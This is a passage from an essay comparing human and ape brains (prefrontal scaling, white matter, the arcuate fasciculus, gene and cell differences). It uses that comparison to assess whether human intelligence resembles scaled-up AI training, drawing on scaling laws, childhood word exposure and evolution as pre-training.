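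Mathematics fits less well with the idea that capacity alone is enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people need to relate at least four items to grasp that every number has a successor. That might explain why other animals never learn to count as we do, but some people don't count that way either. Exact number concepts depend on cultural tools such as number words, which some human groups lack, according to the entry on uniquely human cognition in the online encyclopedia OECS. People in those groups presumably have the same inherited capacity as everyone else. Extra capacity may have made arithmetic learnable, but people still had to invent and teach it.

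### A difference in kind

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that many animals can learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations when the things involved look nothing alike. For example, a young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They think this ability underlies grammar, theory of mind and reasoning about hidden causes, and that other animals lack the system for representing abstract roles that it requires.

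Baboons, chimpanzees and pigeons have all passed versions of a test that seems to require such reasoning. After seeing two identical objects, AA, an animal should choose BB over CD, and after seeing two different objects, EF, it should choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied each set looks and choosing the one that is about as varied as the first.

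They support this with an experiment on two baboons and two people, who saw sets of 16 icons that were either all the same or all different. Both species learned the task. When the researchers cut the first set to two icons, the people did almost as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance whenever the two icons were different. Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this well. A set of identical icons always has an entropy of 0. When the icons are all different, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 16 icons have an entropy of 4 bits and two have only 1. To an animal judging variety, two different icons would therefore look much more like a set of identical icons than 16 different ones would.

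This is a serious problem for a simple capacity theory, because two icons should take less memory than 16. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that animals with limited capacity rely on simple shortcuts, and that the baboons' shortcut happens to work better with more icons. They also cite later successes by crows and apes on matching tasks. But to explain the baboons' results, they need to explain which shortcuts an animal will use, and capacity alone doesn't explain that.

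Other psychologists objected to Penn's conclusion. Hallinan and Kuhlmeier (2008) pointed out that children under two would provide no evidence for a gap in kind, since they share many of other animals' shortcomings. Gentner and Christie (2008) agreed that humans have an exceptional inborn talent for relations, but argued that language and other symbols strengthen this talent, which in turn helps children learn language. A modest inherited difference in degree could therefore grow into a difference in kind during each person's childhood.

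Many linguists place the difference in syntax instead. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that the uniquely human part of language is recursion, such as putting the sentence "it is raining" inside "Mary thinks that it is raining". In a later version of the idea, the essential step is an operation that joins two elements into a unit, which can then join with others. For example, it combines "ate" with "marshmallows", then combines the result with "Wendy". *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* sets out the older case for an innate language faculty, which is that children learn language easily and produce sentences they have never heard, and that human languages share seemingly arbitrary features.

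This theory has the advantage of identifying an operation that a larger memory wouldn't automatically provide. However, linguists have since found exceptions to many of the supposedly universal features. People also struggle with more than two levels of embedding in sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which suggests that memory limits the operation even in humans. Language models now produce fluent grammar without a built-in faculty for it, which shows that general learning can acquire syntax from enough text, although children hear far less language than the models are trained on.

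Animal experiments haven't settled the matter. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite macaques that learned to organise symbols into nested patterns after extra training, and crows that did at least as well. In one crow study, researchers trained two birds to peck pairs of brackets in a nested order, as in {()}, and then tested them with new combinations. Lind and Jon-And argue that the crows could have managed this through simple associations. The closing brackets always had a border around them in training, so the crows could learn to avoid pecking those first and to recognise which bracket usually followed which.

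### Changes of architecture

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) look for the major changes in how brains are organised. They propose five computational architectures, each defined by its basic operations, representations, memory and control flow, which is how information moves through the system and determines what happens next.

| Architecture | Examples | Organisation | What it allows |
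|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Local links between sensing and movement | Simple learning, such as getting used to a stimulus |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | A brain combines signals and directs the body | Learning across several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | Later stages feed back into earlier ones | Working memory and links between events at different times |
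| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several looping systems work in parallel | Predicting the results of actions over different periods |
| Reflective | Humans | The system represents and changes its own control flow | Learning better ways to approach a task |

A new brain architecture can evolve without making an animal cleverer at first. Feeding signals back through the same neurons, for example, can do the work of many extra layers with less energy. Evolution might favour it for that reason alone, and the animal's descendants could later use the loops for working memory. Barron and colleagues call such explanations necessarily speculative, because brains don't fossilise, and offer them as accounts of how the changes could have happened.

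In drawing on the theory of computation, Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasise how much memory a computer has, while Barron's team emphasises how a computer can use memory to direct its own steps. For instance, a program can check nested brackets by putting each opening bracket on a stack and removing the latest one when it reaches the matching closing bracket. A machine with the same amount of memory but no way to use it as a stack would need a separate rule for every arrangement of brackets it might have to check.

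If Barron and colleagues are right, enlarging a brain helps most when the brain already has a suitable architecture. Growth alone would not turn a jellyfish's nerve net into a vertebrate brain. But four of their five architectures appeared long before primates, so monkeys, apes and humans all inherited them. Those four are compatible with the human brain being a scaled-up primate brain, and only the remaining one, reflection, could separate humans from other apes.

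The step to reflection also has the least anatomical evidence. For the earlier architectures, Barron and colleagues can cite differences in wiring between nervous systems. They propose that the front of the human brain produces "virtual" representations of control flow, but they don't say whether these came before language or depended on it. A computer can run a new kind of program without any change to its circuits, so a large enough primate brain might become reflective simply by learning a language. The case for a new architecture would be stronger if human brains turned out to have connections, particularly in the frontal lobes, that an enlarged ape brain would lack.

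## What changed in the human brain besides its size?

The human brain differs from an ape's in its proportions, wiring and cells, as well as its size. What these differences mean for AI depends on whether they reflect a new architecture, new settings or just a larger brain.

A change of settings keeps the architecture (the kinds of units, how they connect and how they learn) and adjusts quantities within it, such as how large each region grows. Other differences follow from size, because a larger brain of the same design has different proportions from a smaller one.

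Artificial networks differ in the same ways. Replacing a recurrent network with a transformer changes the architecture, while giving a transformer more layers and fewer units per layer changes its settings. Other differences result from growth, without anyone choosing them. The table that turns tokens into numbers holds about 31 per cent of the parameters in the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 0.4 per cent in GPT-3, because the rest of the network grew much faster.

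If human intelligence required a new architecture, the step from ape to human does not show a fixed design becoming intelligent by growing. If it required new settings, developers would need to find good settings as well as build larger networks, which takes experiments but perhaps no new idea. Differences that result from size do not count against the analogy, because they are part of growing a brain.

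### The front of the brain

Many accounts of human intelligence emphasise the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. It helps people plan, reason and keep information in mind. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it makes up as much as 29 per cent of the cortex's surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus monkeys.

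A larger share doesn't show that evolution singled out this region. Suppose that across primates

prefrontal volume = a × (volume of the whole cortex)^b

If prefrontal size scales with cortex size raised to a power b greater than 1, the prefrontal share of the cortex rises whenever the cortex grows, in any species. Humans are therefore exceptional only if they lie above the line that fits other primates.

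In *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, Barton and Venditti (2013) analyzed five data sets, accounting for the primate family tree. They found that human frontal lobes are as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. Relative to those structures, the frontal cortex changed at an unremarkable rate on the branch leading to humans, and faster on some other branches.

Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, using brain scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They measured grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, and white matter, which consists mostly of long axons.

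| Average volume (cm³) | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter of the cortex | 34.4 | 134 | 512 |
| Prefrontal grey matter | 4.4 (13%) | 23.2 (17%) | 105 (21%) |
| Grey matter of the primary visual area | 3.3 (11%) | 7.5 (6%) | 14.0 (3%) |
| White matter beneath the cortex | 21.8 | 119 | 443 |
| White matter at the front of the brain | 1.1 (5%) | 8.5 (7%) | 52.3 (12%) |

With only three species, Donahue and colleagues couldn't properly test whether humans are exceptional, but their averages show why the dispute has lasted. A line through the macaque and the chimpanzee has a slope of about 1.22 and predicts 120 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter for a cortex as large as ours. The actual human figure is 12 per cent lower. Predicting from the primary visual area, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, gives 82 cubic centimetres, and the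 actual figure is 28 per cent higher.

The human prefrontal cortex looks rather large when compared with the visual area, but slightly small when compared with the whole cortex. The visual area grew slowly, presumably because people don't see much better than chimpanzees, so most of the cortex looks enlarged beside it. Donahue's team chose it because it has changed little in evolution, which makes it a reasonable baseline for measuring how much the rest of the cortex has grown. The comparison with the whole cortex is more useful for judging whether an ape brain of human size would have had a prefrontal cortex like ours, and it shows no excess in humans.

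Neuron counts also give no sign of special growth in the human prefrontal cortex. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (Gabi et al., 2016) reported that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons are prefrontal in humans and in other primates. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* gives a similar figure for the equivalent areas in mice.

Donahue's team objected that Gabi and colleagues had counted only the cortex in front of a landmark deep in the brain, which leaves out part of the prefrontal cortex. Based on the volumes in Donahue's study, this method misses 26 per cent of the prefrontal cortex in humans and 24 per cent in macaques. If the missing part has the same density of neurons, the prefrontal cortex would contain about 11 per cent of cortical neurons in humans and 10 per cent in macaques. With a broader definition of the prefrontal cortex, the shares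 would be about 14 and 11 per cent. The objection is fair, but the corrected figures still don't show a large human excess.

The prefrontal cortex can take up a larger share of the volume than of the neurons because its neurons are more spread out. *Parallel trends in cortical gray and white matter architecture and connections* reports that neurons are less densely packed in the human prefrontal cortex than in the macaque's, which leaves more room for branches and synapses. In AI terms, the prefrontal cortex may have kept its share of the units while gaining a larger share of the parameters.

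Frontal white matter is the best remaining evidence that the human brain is an exception to primate scaling. Extrapolating from macaques and chimpanzees gives 41 cubic centimetres of white matter at the front of a human brain, but scans show 52, about a quarter more. The extra tissue could come from thicker axons, more branching or more fibres arriving from elsewhere. However, two species are a weak basis for a prediction, and Gabi's and Barton's teams both found no unusual frontal white matter in their own data.

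Some smaller areas may have grown more than the prefrontal cortex as a whole. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* cites measurements of two left-side areas important for speech. They are 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, compared with 4.5 times for the whole prefrontal cortex in Donahue's data. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* likewise finds that some parts expanded more than others. Neither comparison can show how large these areas would be in a third ape species with a human-sized brain.

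*Understanding the human brain*, a review by DeCasien, Barton and Higham, describes whether the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large as unresolved until researchers agree on criteria and collect more data. Even if it is, the difference might reflect only an adjustment to existing brain development. The review describes experiments in which breeding guppies for the size of one brain region changed that region within a few generations and left the others the same.

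The human brain probably changed late in its evolution in ways that size alone can't explain. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans, but DeCasien and colleagues report that modern humans have rounder skulls, larger regions at the upper back of the cortex, and a larger cerebellum.

### New connections

Differences in wiring would be better evidence of a new architecture than differences in the size of regions. Researchers use diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue, to compare the wiring of living brains. Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, so software can trace each bundle's likely route. The method can miss connections, especially very long or very short ones.

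Much of the research has focused on the arcuate fasciculus, an arched bundle of nerve fibers that connects the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to the frontal lobe and is important for language. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues found that it reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques.

That could still be a side effect of growth. If one patch of cortex expands, it pushes its neighbours along the surface, and their connections move with them. A bundle might then seem to have reached new areas when it still ends in the same ones.

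Eichert, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-species cortical alignment identifies different types of anatomical reorganization*, found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They mapped how much myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, each part of the cortex contains. Myelin content is high in areas for movement and the senses and low elsewhere. They then used a computer to stretch the chimpanzee and macaque maps until they matched the human one. They applied the same stretching to maps of where each bundle ends and compared the results with real human bundles.

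The stretched maps predicted most of the examined bundles well, so growth and movement of areas explained most of the difference. The clear exception was the arcuate fasciculus, which in humans extended into parts of the temporal lobe that the chimpanzee and macaque versions didn't reach even after stretching. This is the best evidence so far for a change in wiring that growth alone didn't produce. The method works less well at the front of the brain, where the myelin map has few landmarks.

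Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, extended the search to the whole cortex. They described every point on its surface by how strongly it connects to each of 18 bundles that humans, chimpanzees and macaques share. For each human point they then looked for the most similar point anywhere in the other species, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

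D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

pᵢ is the share of the human point's connections that belong to bundle i, and qᵢ is the corresponding share for the point in the other species. Identical profiles give D = 0. If a human point has half its connections in each of two bundles, while the closest chimpanzee point has a tenth in one and nine-tenths in the other, D is about 0.51.

The points in the human brain with the poorest matches in chimpanzees were mostly in the temporal lobe, the area where it meets the parietal lobe, and part of the frontal lobe. Bryant and colleagues therefore argue against treating the prefrontal cortex as the main seat of human uniqueness. The arcuate fasciculus seems to have changed in two steps. Its frontal connections are present to some extent in chimpanzees but not in macaques, while its extension into the middle of the temporal lobe appears only in humans. This extension is present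 on both sides of the brain, although language depends mainly on the left, so it probably has functions besides language.

The team compared only bundles that all three species have, so their method could not have discovered a completely new one. They found that these shared bundles differed in their endpoints and strengths.

The arcuate fasciculus is not new in humans. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identified it in marmosets, small monkeys whose ancestors split from ours about 35 million years ago. Chemical tracers, which follow individual axons and are more reliable than scans, confirmed the route. In one frontal area, the marmoset's connection resembled the human one more than the macaque's did. Marmosets call to each other often, so this connection may have strengthened separately in both lineages. It evidently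 isn't enough to produce language. As in the other studies, only the human bundle reached the middle of the temporal lobe.

### A network with more long-distance links

In *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2019) compared whole networks instead of single bundles. They divided the cortex into 72 matching areas and traced the connections between them in 57 women and 20 female chimpanzees. The two networks were broadly alike, but 33 connections, about 6 per cent of the human total, appeared in at least 60 per cent of the women and in none of the chimpanzees, while only three appeared in chimpanzees alone.

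Many of the 33 human-only connections involved association cortex, which combines information instead of handling one sense or movement. Nine of them linked areas involved in language. The median length of the human-only connections was 74 millimetres, compared with 36 for connections found in both species.

The team then measured how central each shared connection was, meaning how many of the shortest routes through the network use it. The typical connection between association areas that combine several senses was about 17 per cent more central in humans, while the typical connection between areas for basic sensation and movement was more than 40 per cent less central.

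These scans can't prove that chimpanzees lack the 33 connections. If scans detected a faint connection in only one chimpanzee in ten, they would have a 12 per cent chance of missing it in all 20 animals. Chimpanzees may also have lost some connections that our common ancestor had. The study included no other primate for comparison, so it can't determine which species changed.

Ardesch and colleagues leave open whether the increase in brain size caused these differences. Larger size may favour local connections, because long axons use more material and energy, and the human network was slightly more divided into self-contained groups of areas. The additional long connections between association areas are harder to explain this way. Size could still account for them if association cortex takes up a greater share of any larger primate brain and its connections grow with it. Eichert's stretching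 method could test this for each connection, but only scans of many more primate species would show what a typical large brain looks like.

### Cells that work differently

Brain cells may also have changed in ways that scans can't detect. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues measured gene activity in single cells from the temporal cortex of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Humans had essentially the same types of cells as the other apes, in similar proportions. Only a few hundred genes had activity patterns unique to humans, and many of them affect synapses. Gene activity had diverged faster in glia, the brain's support cells, than in neurons.

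This looks more like new settings than a new architecture, since the cells are the same but the activity of some of their genes has changed. DeCasien and colleagues cite studies that found human-specific gene activity outside the cortex too, in the cerebellum and the hypothalamus. Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* adds that evolution seems to have reshaped the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, probably in a way that increases attention to social signals. A developer might compare this to changing what a network is trained to do. Such a change could greatly affect what a brain learns without adding neurons.

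Large neurons in the human cortex have surprisingly few ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's outer membrane that let charged atoms through to produce signals. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from large cortical neurons in ten mammal species. Across nine of the species, those with bigger neurons had more channels in a given area of membrane, so the total flow of charged atoms through a given volume of cortex stayed about the same. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this pattern predicted.

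Humans depart from a scaling rule here, so brain size doesn't explain the result. The team suggested that having fewer channels might save energy that the brain could use elsewhere. However, the nine other species included macaques and marmosets but no apes. Chimpanzee neurons might be just as unusual, in which case having fewer channels can't explain what separates us from chimpanzees. The human tissue also came from patients having brain surgery, although the researchers used parts that appeared healthy.

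Human neurons may also do more computation than those of smaller mammals. In 2024 Ido Aizenbud and colleagues built detailed computer models of human and rat neurons, then trained artificial networks to predict when each model would fire. The team found the human neurons harder to imitate and attributed this largely to the neurons' bigger, more branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) and the properties of their synapses. If so, comparing neuron counts understates how much more computation a human brain can do than a rat's.

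It is less clear that the complexity of human neurons affects the gap between humans and apes. Aizenbud's team compared humans with rats, and a larger brain might have more elaborate neurons anyway. The human cortex may have fewer neurons than expected, but that is only weak evidence that its neurons are also more complex than those of other primates.

Glia may affect learning more directly. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human cells that develop into glia into the brains of newborn mice. The human cells spread and matured into astrocytes, star-shaped glia that regulate synapses. Astrocytes are much larger in humans than in mice. Synapses in the transplanted mice strengthened more easily, and the mice learned faster to associate a tone with a shock and to find the way out of a maze. Mice that received mouse cells did not learn faster.

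The experiment shows that changing the support cells, or glia, can improve learning throughout much of a brain without adding neurons. Nobody transplanted chimpanzee glia for comparison, and they might have worked just as well. One part of the human prefrontal cortex has more glia per neuron than the same area in monkeys and other apes, but the ratio is about what we would expect for a brain of our size.

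### Genes that add neurons and genes that rewire them

Human genetics offers some of the best evidence that scale mattered. The gene ARHGAP11B arose as a partial copy of an older gene about five million years ago, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues found that it causes the cells that produce cortical neurons to multiply. When they added it to mouse embryos, the cortex gained more of these cells and sometimes folded, though a mouse's cortex is normally smooth. Other researchers later used it to enlarge the cortex of marmoset fetuses.

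The NOTCH2NL genes, which are also partial copies found only in humans, have a similar effect through a different mechanism. Two teams reported in 2018 that these genes delay precursor cells from turning into neurons, so the precursors keep dividing and eventually produce more neurons. People missing the stretch of DNA that includes these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, although that stretch also contains other genes.

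Small delays can have large effects because one extra round in which every precursor cell divides in two would double the number of neurons. The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which corresponds to only 1.3 extra rounds. Real development is less uniform than this, but the calculation shows how a few genetic changes could enlarge a brain without redesigning it.

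More neurons seem to help, at least in mice. Lei Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with ARHGAP11B had more cortical neurons and adapted better when a memory task changed. But ARHGAP11B appeared long before the main growth of hominin brains, so it can't have been enough to cause that growth by itself.

SRGAP2C, another gene copy found only in humans, affects connections between neurons. It interferes with the older gene it came from, so synapses mature more slowly and become more numerous. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues gave mice this gene and found that neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more input from distant cortical areas. The mice also became better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers, and neither change required a larger brain.

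The mouse experiments support both sides, since a gene that adds neurons can improve learning and so can one that adds connections between existing neurons. They do not show how much each kind of change contributed to the human mind, because a mouse with one human gene is very different from an early hominin.

### Was there enough time for a redesign?

Jeff Hawkins, who popularised the idea of a uniform cortex, is also credited with arguing that the human brain must have grown mainly by adding more of the cortex it already had. The human cortex grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and complex new machinery evolves slowly because each useful part has to arise by chance and spread.

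Measured per generation, though, the growth was not especially fast. Hominin brains roughly tripled in about three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years each, an average increase of about 0.001 per cent per generation. Brain size among living people varies by about 10 per cent either side of the average, so three million years allowed time for much more selection than this growth required. Mutations were not scarce either, since humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, though most of those differences probably have no effect.

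The argument is strongest against theories that need many intricate new parts. A new brain module with its own cell types and connections would presumably require many genes to change together, and the comparisons of cells and bundles haven't found such a module. The argument is much weaker against small changes that act throughout the brain. SRGAP2C is a single gene, and in the guppies a brain region changed size within a few generations.

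AI provides a good example of a small change with a large effect. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft found that an ordinary image-recognition network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images used to train it. They then added shortcuts that carry a signal past a few layers and add it back in afterwards. This change to how the layers connect takes very little code, and it let them successfully train a network with 152 layers. A similar change in the human brain could have evolved in far less time than a new region.

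### Sorting the changes

The table gives the most likely category for each difference, assuming that the comparison is accurate.

| Difference in humans | Most likely category | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prefrontal share of the cortex | Follows from size | It looks like an exception beside the visual area |
| More white matter at the front | Settings | Other teams found no excess |
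| Rounder brain than a Neanderthal's | Settings | Its effect on thinking is unknown |
| Arcuate fasciculus extends further into the temporal lobe | Architecture, on a small scale | It might only be a setting for how far an old bundle grows |
| More long links between association areas | Follows from size, or architecture | Too few large-brained primates for comparison |
| Different gene activity in shared cell types | Settings | Some of the genes might alter how synapses learn |
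| Fewer ion channels | Settings | Apes might have the same feature |
| Larger, more complex neurons | Follows from size, or settings | Most comparisons are with rodents |
| Glia that improve learning | Settings | Ape glia might do the same |

The boundary between architecture and settings is clearer in a network than in a brain. A developer can often change a setting by editing one number, while a new architecture requires new code. Nobody can read a genome well enough to make that distinction. The arcuate fasciculus counts as architecture because it changed which areas connect directly. But if a small increase in some growth signal made it longer, the genetic change would be more like a change of setting.

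Learning rules are the biggest gap in the table. A change in how synapses adjust their strength would count as an architectural change and could matter more than all the other changes, but it might leave the brain's proportions, bundles and cell types unchanged. The altered synapse genes in Jorstad's data may reflect such a change, though they could equally affect only how fast or strongly synapses respond.

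On present evidence, the human brain is an enlarged ape brain with many altered settings and at least one notable change in wiring. This is compatible with Believer's phrase "3x scale plus some finetuning", but it doesn't show how much the finetuning mattered. An ape with three times the neurons and the old settings might have been nearly human, or only slightly cleverer than other apes, with a brain that used much more energy. We can't tell which from the fossil record, because the surviving lineage changed in both size and settings.

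## Is a long childhood like a longer training run?

The human brain evolved to be larger and to take much longer to mature. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports that many markers of development take twice as long in humans as in other apes. Supporters of the analogy with AI can cite this extra time as evidence. In Patel's interview, Carl Shulman treated a bigger brain and a longer childhood as two ways of using more compute, like training a bigger model for longer. This comparison holds only if the extra years are mainly extra training. They might instead change how the brain learns, or be a side effect of growing a large brain.

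### Compute over a lifetime

Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, has put the idea into a formula:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations that a brain or network performs per second, T is the number of seconds it spends learning, and P is the total number of operations. Cannell expects capability to follow P, as long as the system learns efficiently and has enough memory for its data. He puts a cat at about 2 × 10^21 operations, a raven at 2 × 10^22, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and a human at 10^25. If a human learns for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, the human total implies 10^16 operations per second. In 2022 he used the trend in training compute to predict that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032.

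Cannell estimates that humans get about ten times the effective training of a chimpanzee: a factor of three from the larger brain, a factor of two from slower development, and the rest from a small allowance for a better architecture. In the same discussion he gives chimpanzees 10^8 seconds of learning and humans 10^9, which, combined with the larger brain, would make the gap about thirtyfold. But 10^8 seconds is only about three years, far too short a learning period for an animal that rarely gives birth before its teens.

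The ranking is plausible but isn't a strong test of the formula. Animals with larger brains tend to live longer, so ranking them by brain size alone would give much the same order. Also, nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many operations a brain performs per second.

A tenfold increase is also small by the standards of AI. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling a model's size cuts the penalty for limited size by 32 per cent, and doubling its data cuts the penalty for limited data by 22 per cent. Brains may not follow the same curve. But if such a small increase turned an ape into a human, either extra compute improved our ancestors' abilities far more than those percentages suggest, or much of the improvement came from other changes.

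### How many years would a brain need?

Shulman applied the Chinchilla result to people and concluded that a human-sized brain should ideally get "many millions of years of education". We can reproduce the estimate by treating the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and allowing 20 items of data for each, which gives 2 × 10^15 items. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 21 million waking seconds a year, so the number of years needed depends on how many items a person takes in per second.

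| What counts as an item | Items per waking second | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new object every ten seconds | 0.1 | 950 million |
| One experience a second | 1 | 95 million |
| Ten experiences a second | 10 | 9.5 million |
| One signal a second from each fibre of the optic nerves | 2 million | 48 |

*Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) uses the first rate for babies. At one item per second, thirty years of waking life would supply about 630 million items, less than a three-millionth of the requirement. At the last rate, a person would have received almost all the required items by middle age.

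No one knows which row is right. Neighbouring fibres in the optic nerve carry similar signals, and a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so two million items per second is surely too many. But a second of sight and sound probably contains more information than one word. The figure of 20 also came from networks trained on text, and another kind of network learning from other data could need a different ratio.

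The ratio also assumes a fixed amount of compute to divide between a larger model and more data, a constraint that didn't apply to the evolution of brains. A larger brain needs more food, and a longer learning period raises the risk of dying young, but no fixed budget of operations links the two. When learning time is the tighter limit, it makes sense to grow a brain larger than the ratio would give, because a larger network learns more from the same data. Shulman may be right that animals are badly undertrained compared with AI models, but that wouldn't imply that their brains are poorly designed.

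### The cost of learning slowly

Shulman's explanation for the short training is mortality. Suppose half of all surviving animals die every h months. The share still alive after t months is

survival = 2^(−t/h)

In Shulman's example h is three months, roughly the situation of a small mammal or lizard. Half of the animals are alive at three months, but only one in 1,024 at 30 months. Shulman describes lengthening childhood from three months to 30 as a 1,024-fold loss. Compared with animals that stop learning at three months, the loss is 512-fold, which still supports his argument, because a slow learner would need to leave 512 times as many offspring to break even. If h were ten years, the same delay would reduce the number of survivors by only 14 per cent. By contrast, training a network for ten times as long costs about ten times as much, however long it has already run.

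This assumes that the risk of death stays the same whatever the species does. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* suggests that parents who feed and protect their young for longer can offset the danger of slow development. *Slowly but Surely* tested this in primates. Species with larger brains start breeding later, so their young are exposed to danger for longer, yet more of them survive to breeding age. The benefit already appears in the first year of life, and brain size has about twice the effect of body size. Young animals can do little to protect themselves at that age, so clever parents are the most likely explanation.

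High mortality probably explains why mice don't have long childhoods, but in primates larger brains seem to have made slow development less of a disadvantage. That fits Shulman's view that humans entered a niche where bigger brains and longer childhoods reinforced each other.

More time would not necessarily have kept making other animals cleverer. Many zoo animals live well beyond their usual lifespan in the wild, and none has learned grammar in the extra years. The mortality argument explains why evolution didn't lengthen childhood, but a longer childhood also requires the brain to stay ready to learn.

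### Learning from fewer words

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). At those monthly rates, a 13-year-old would have heard between 16 and 156 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a similar range of 10 to 100 million by adolescence. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to a billion by age 13, but to reach the upper figure, a child would have to hear about 220 words every waking minute.

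If a child hears 100 million words while growing up, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens are about 14,000 times as many. Newer models train on many trillions. *Reading Without a Reader* treats such ratios as rough illustrations, because web text is unlike the speech children hear, and children also see, touch and interact with things.

The ratio also exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per unit of experience. A model trained on trillions of words has learned far more about law, chemistry and foreign languages than any teenager. A fairer test is to measure how much text a model needs to reach a child's level.

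Children are well ahead on that test too. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), language models need many orders of magnitude more words than a child hears before they do anything useful. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have tried to narrow the gap by competing to train the best models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. They aim to cut the cost of training and make experiments on models more likely to apply to people, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

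Grammar seems easier than meaning to learn from so little text. *Baby Scale* trained models on transcripts of videos recorded around individual children between 6 and 36 months old. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. That is unsurprising, because a transcript leaves out most of what a toddler sees and does. Adding video doesn't yet solve the problem. Lin, Rust and colleagues found that current models that combine vision and language depend on carefully matched pictures and captions, and fail to make use of video from a child's point of view, where people often talk about things that aren't in the frame.

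A large brain could explain some of the children's advantage, since larger networks learn more from each example, but it probably can't explain all of it. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens would have a loss of 4.29, and would typically give the correct next token a probability of 1.4 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for Chinchilla itself. This estimate is rough, because it extends the formula far below the smallest data set that Hoffmann's team used. But it suggests that a brain that learned in the same way as a transformer would struggle with a child's data, however many synapses it had.

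So children must have a better learning method, richer data or a head start. *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising gains in the BabyLM Challenge came from changes to the models' architecture and to what they were trained to predict. This favours the first explanation, although the rules limited how much data competitors could use, so they had little choice but to improve something else.

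Children also seem to get better at learning as they go, which a network does not do over a longer training run. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compared vocabulary growth with the amount of language heard or read. Children learned more from each extra thousand words than from the previous thousand, while language models got a constant proportional return, even when trained on speech directed at children.

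### Evolution as pre-training

The head start could come from evolution. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed this in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He called the difference in sample efficiency a puzzle, though he guessed that it doesn't matter for progress in AI. Language models start from random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore placed pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He placed what a model learns from its prompt somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A prompt can hold about a million tokens, roughly the number of words a child in a talkative household hears in a month.

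Patel asked why companies put so much work into training models to use particular programs if models learn so efficiently from their prompts. Amodei answered that the purpose is to make the models generalise, and that nobody intends to cover every skill. That may be right, but a person wouldn't need this training, because people can learn on the job.

"Somewhere between" evolution and learning covers an enormous range. In a 2020 draft report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations during childhood and early adulthood, and that the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors performed about 10^41. For the second figure, she assumed that all the animals alive at a typical time together performed 10^25 operations a second, for about a billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, so a forecaster who may choose any point between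 them can justify almost any date for human-level AI.

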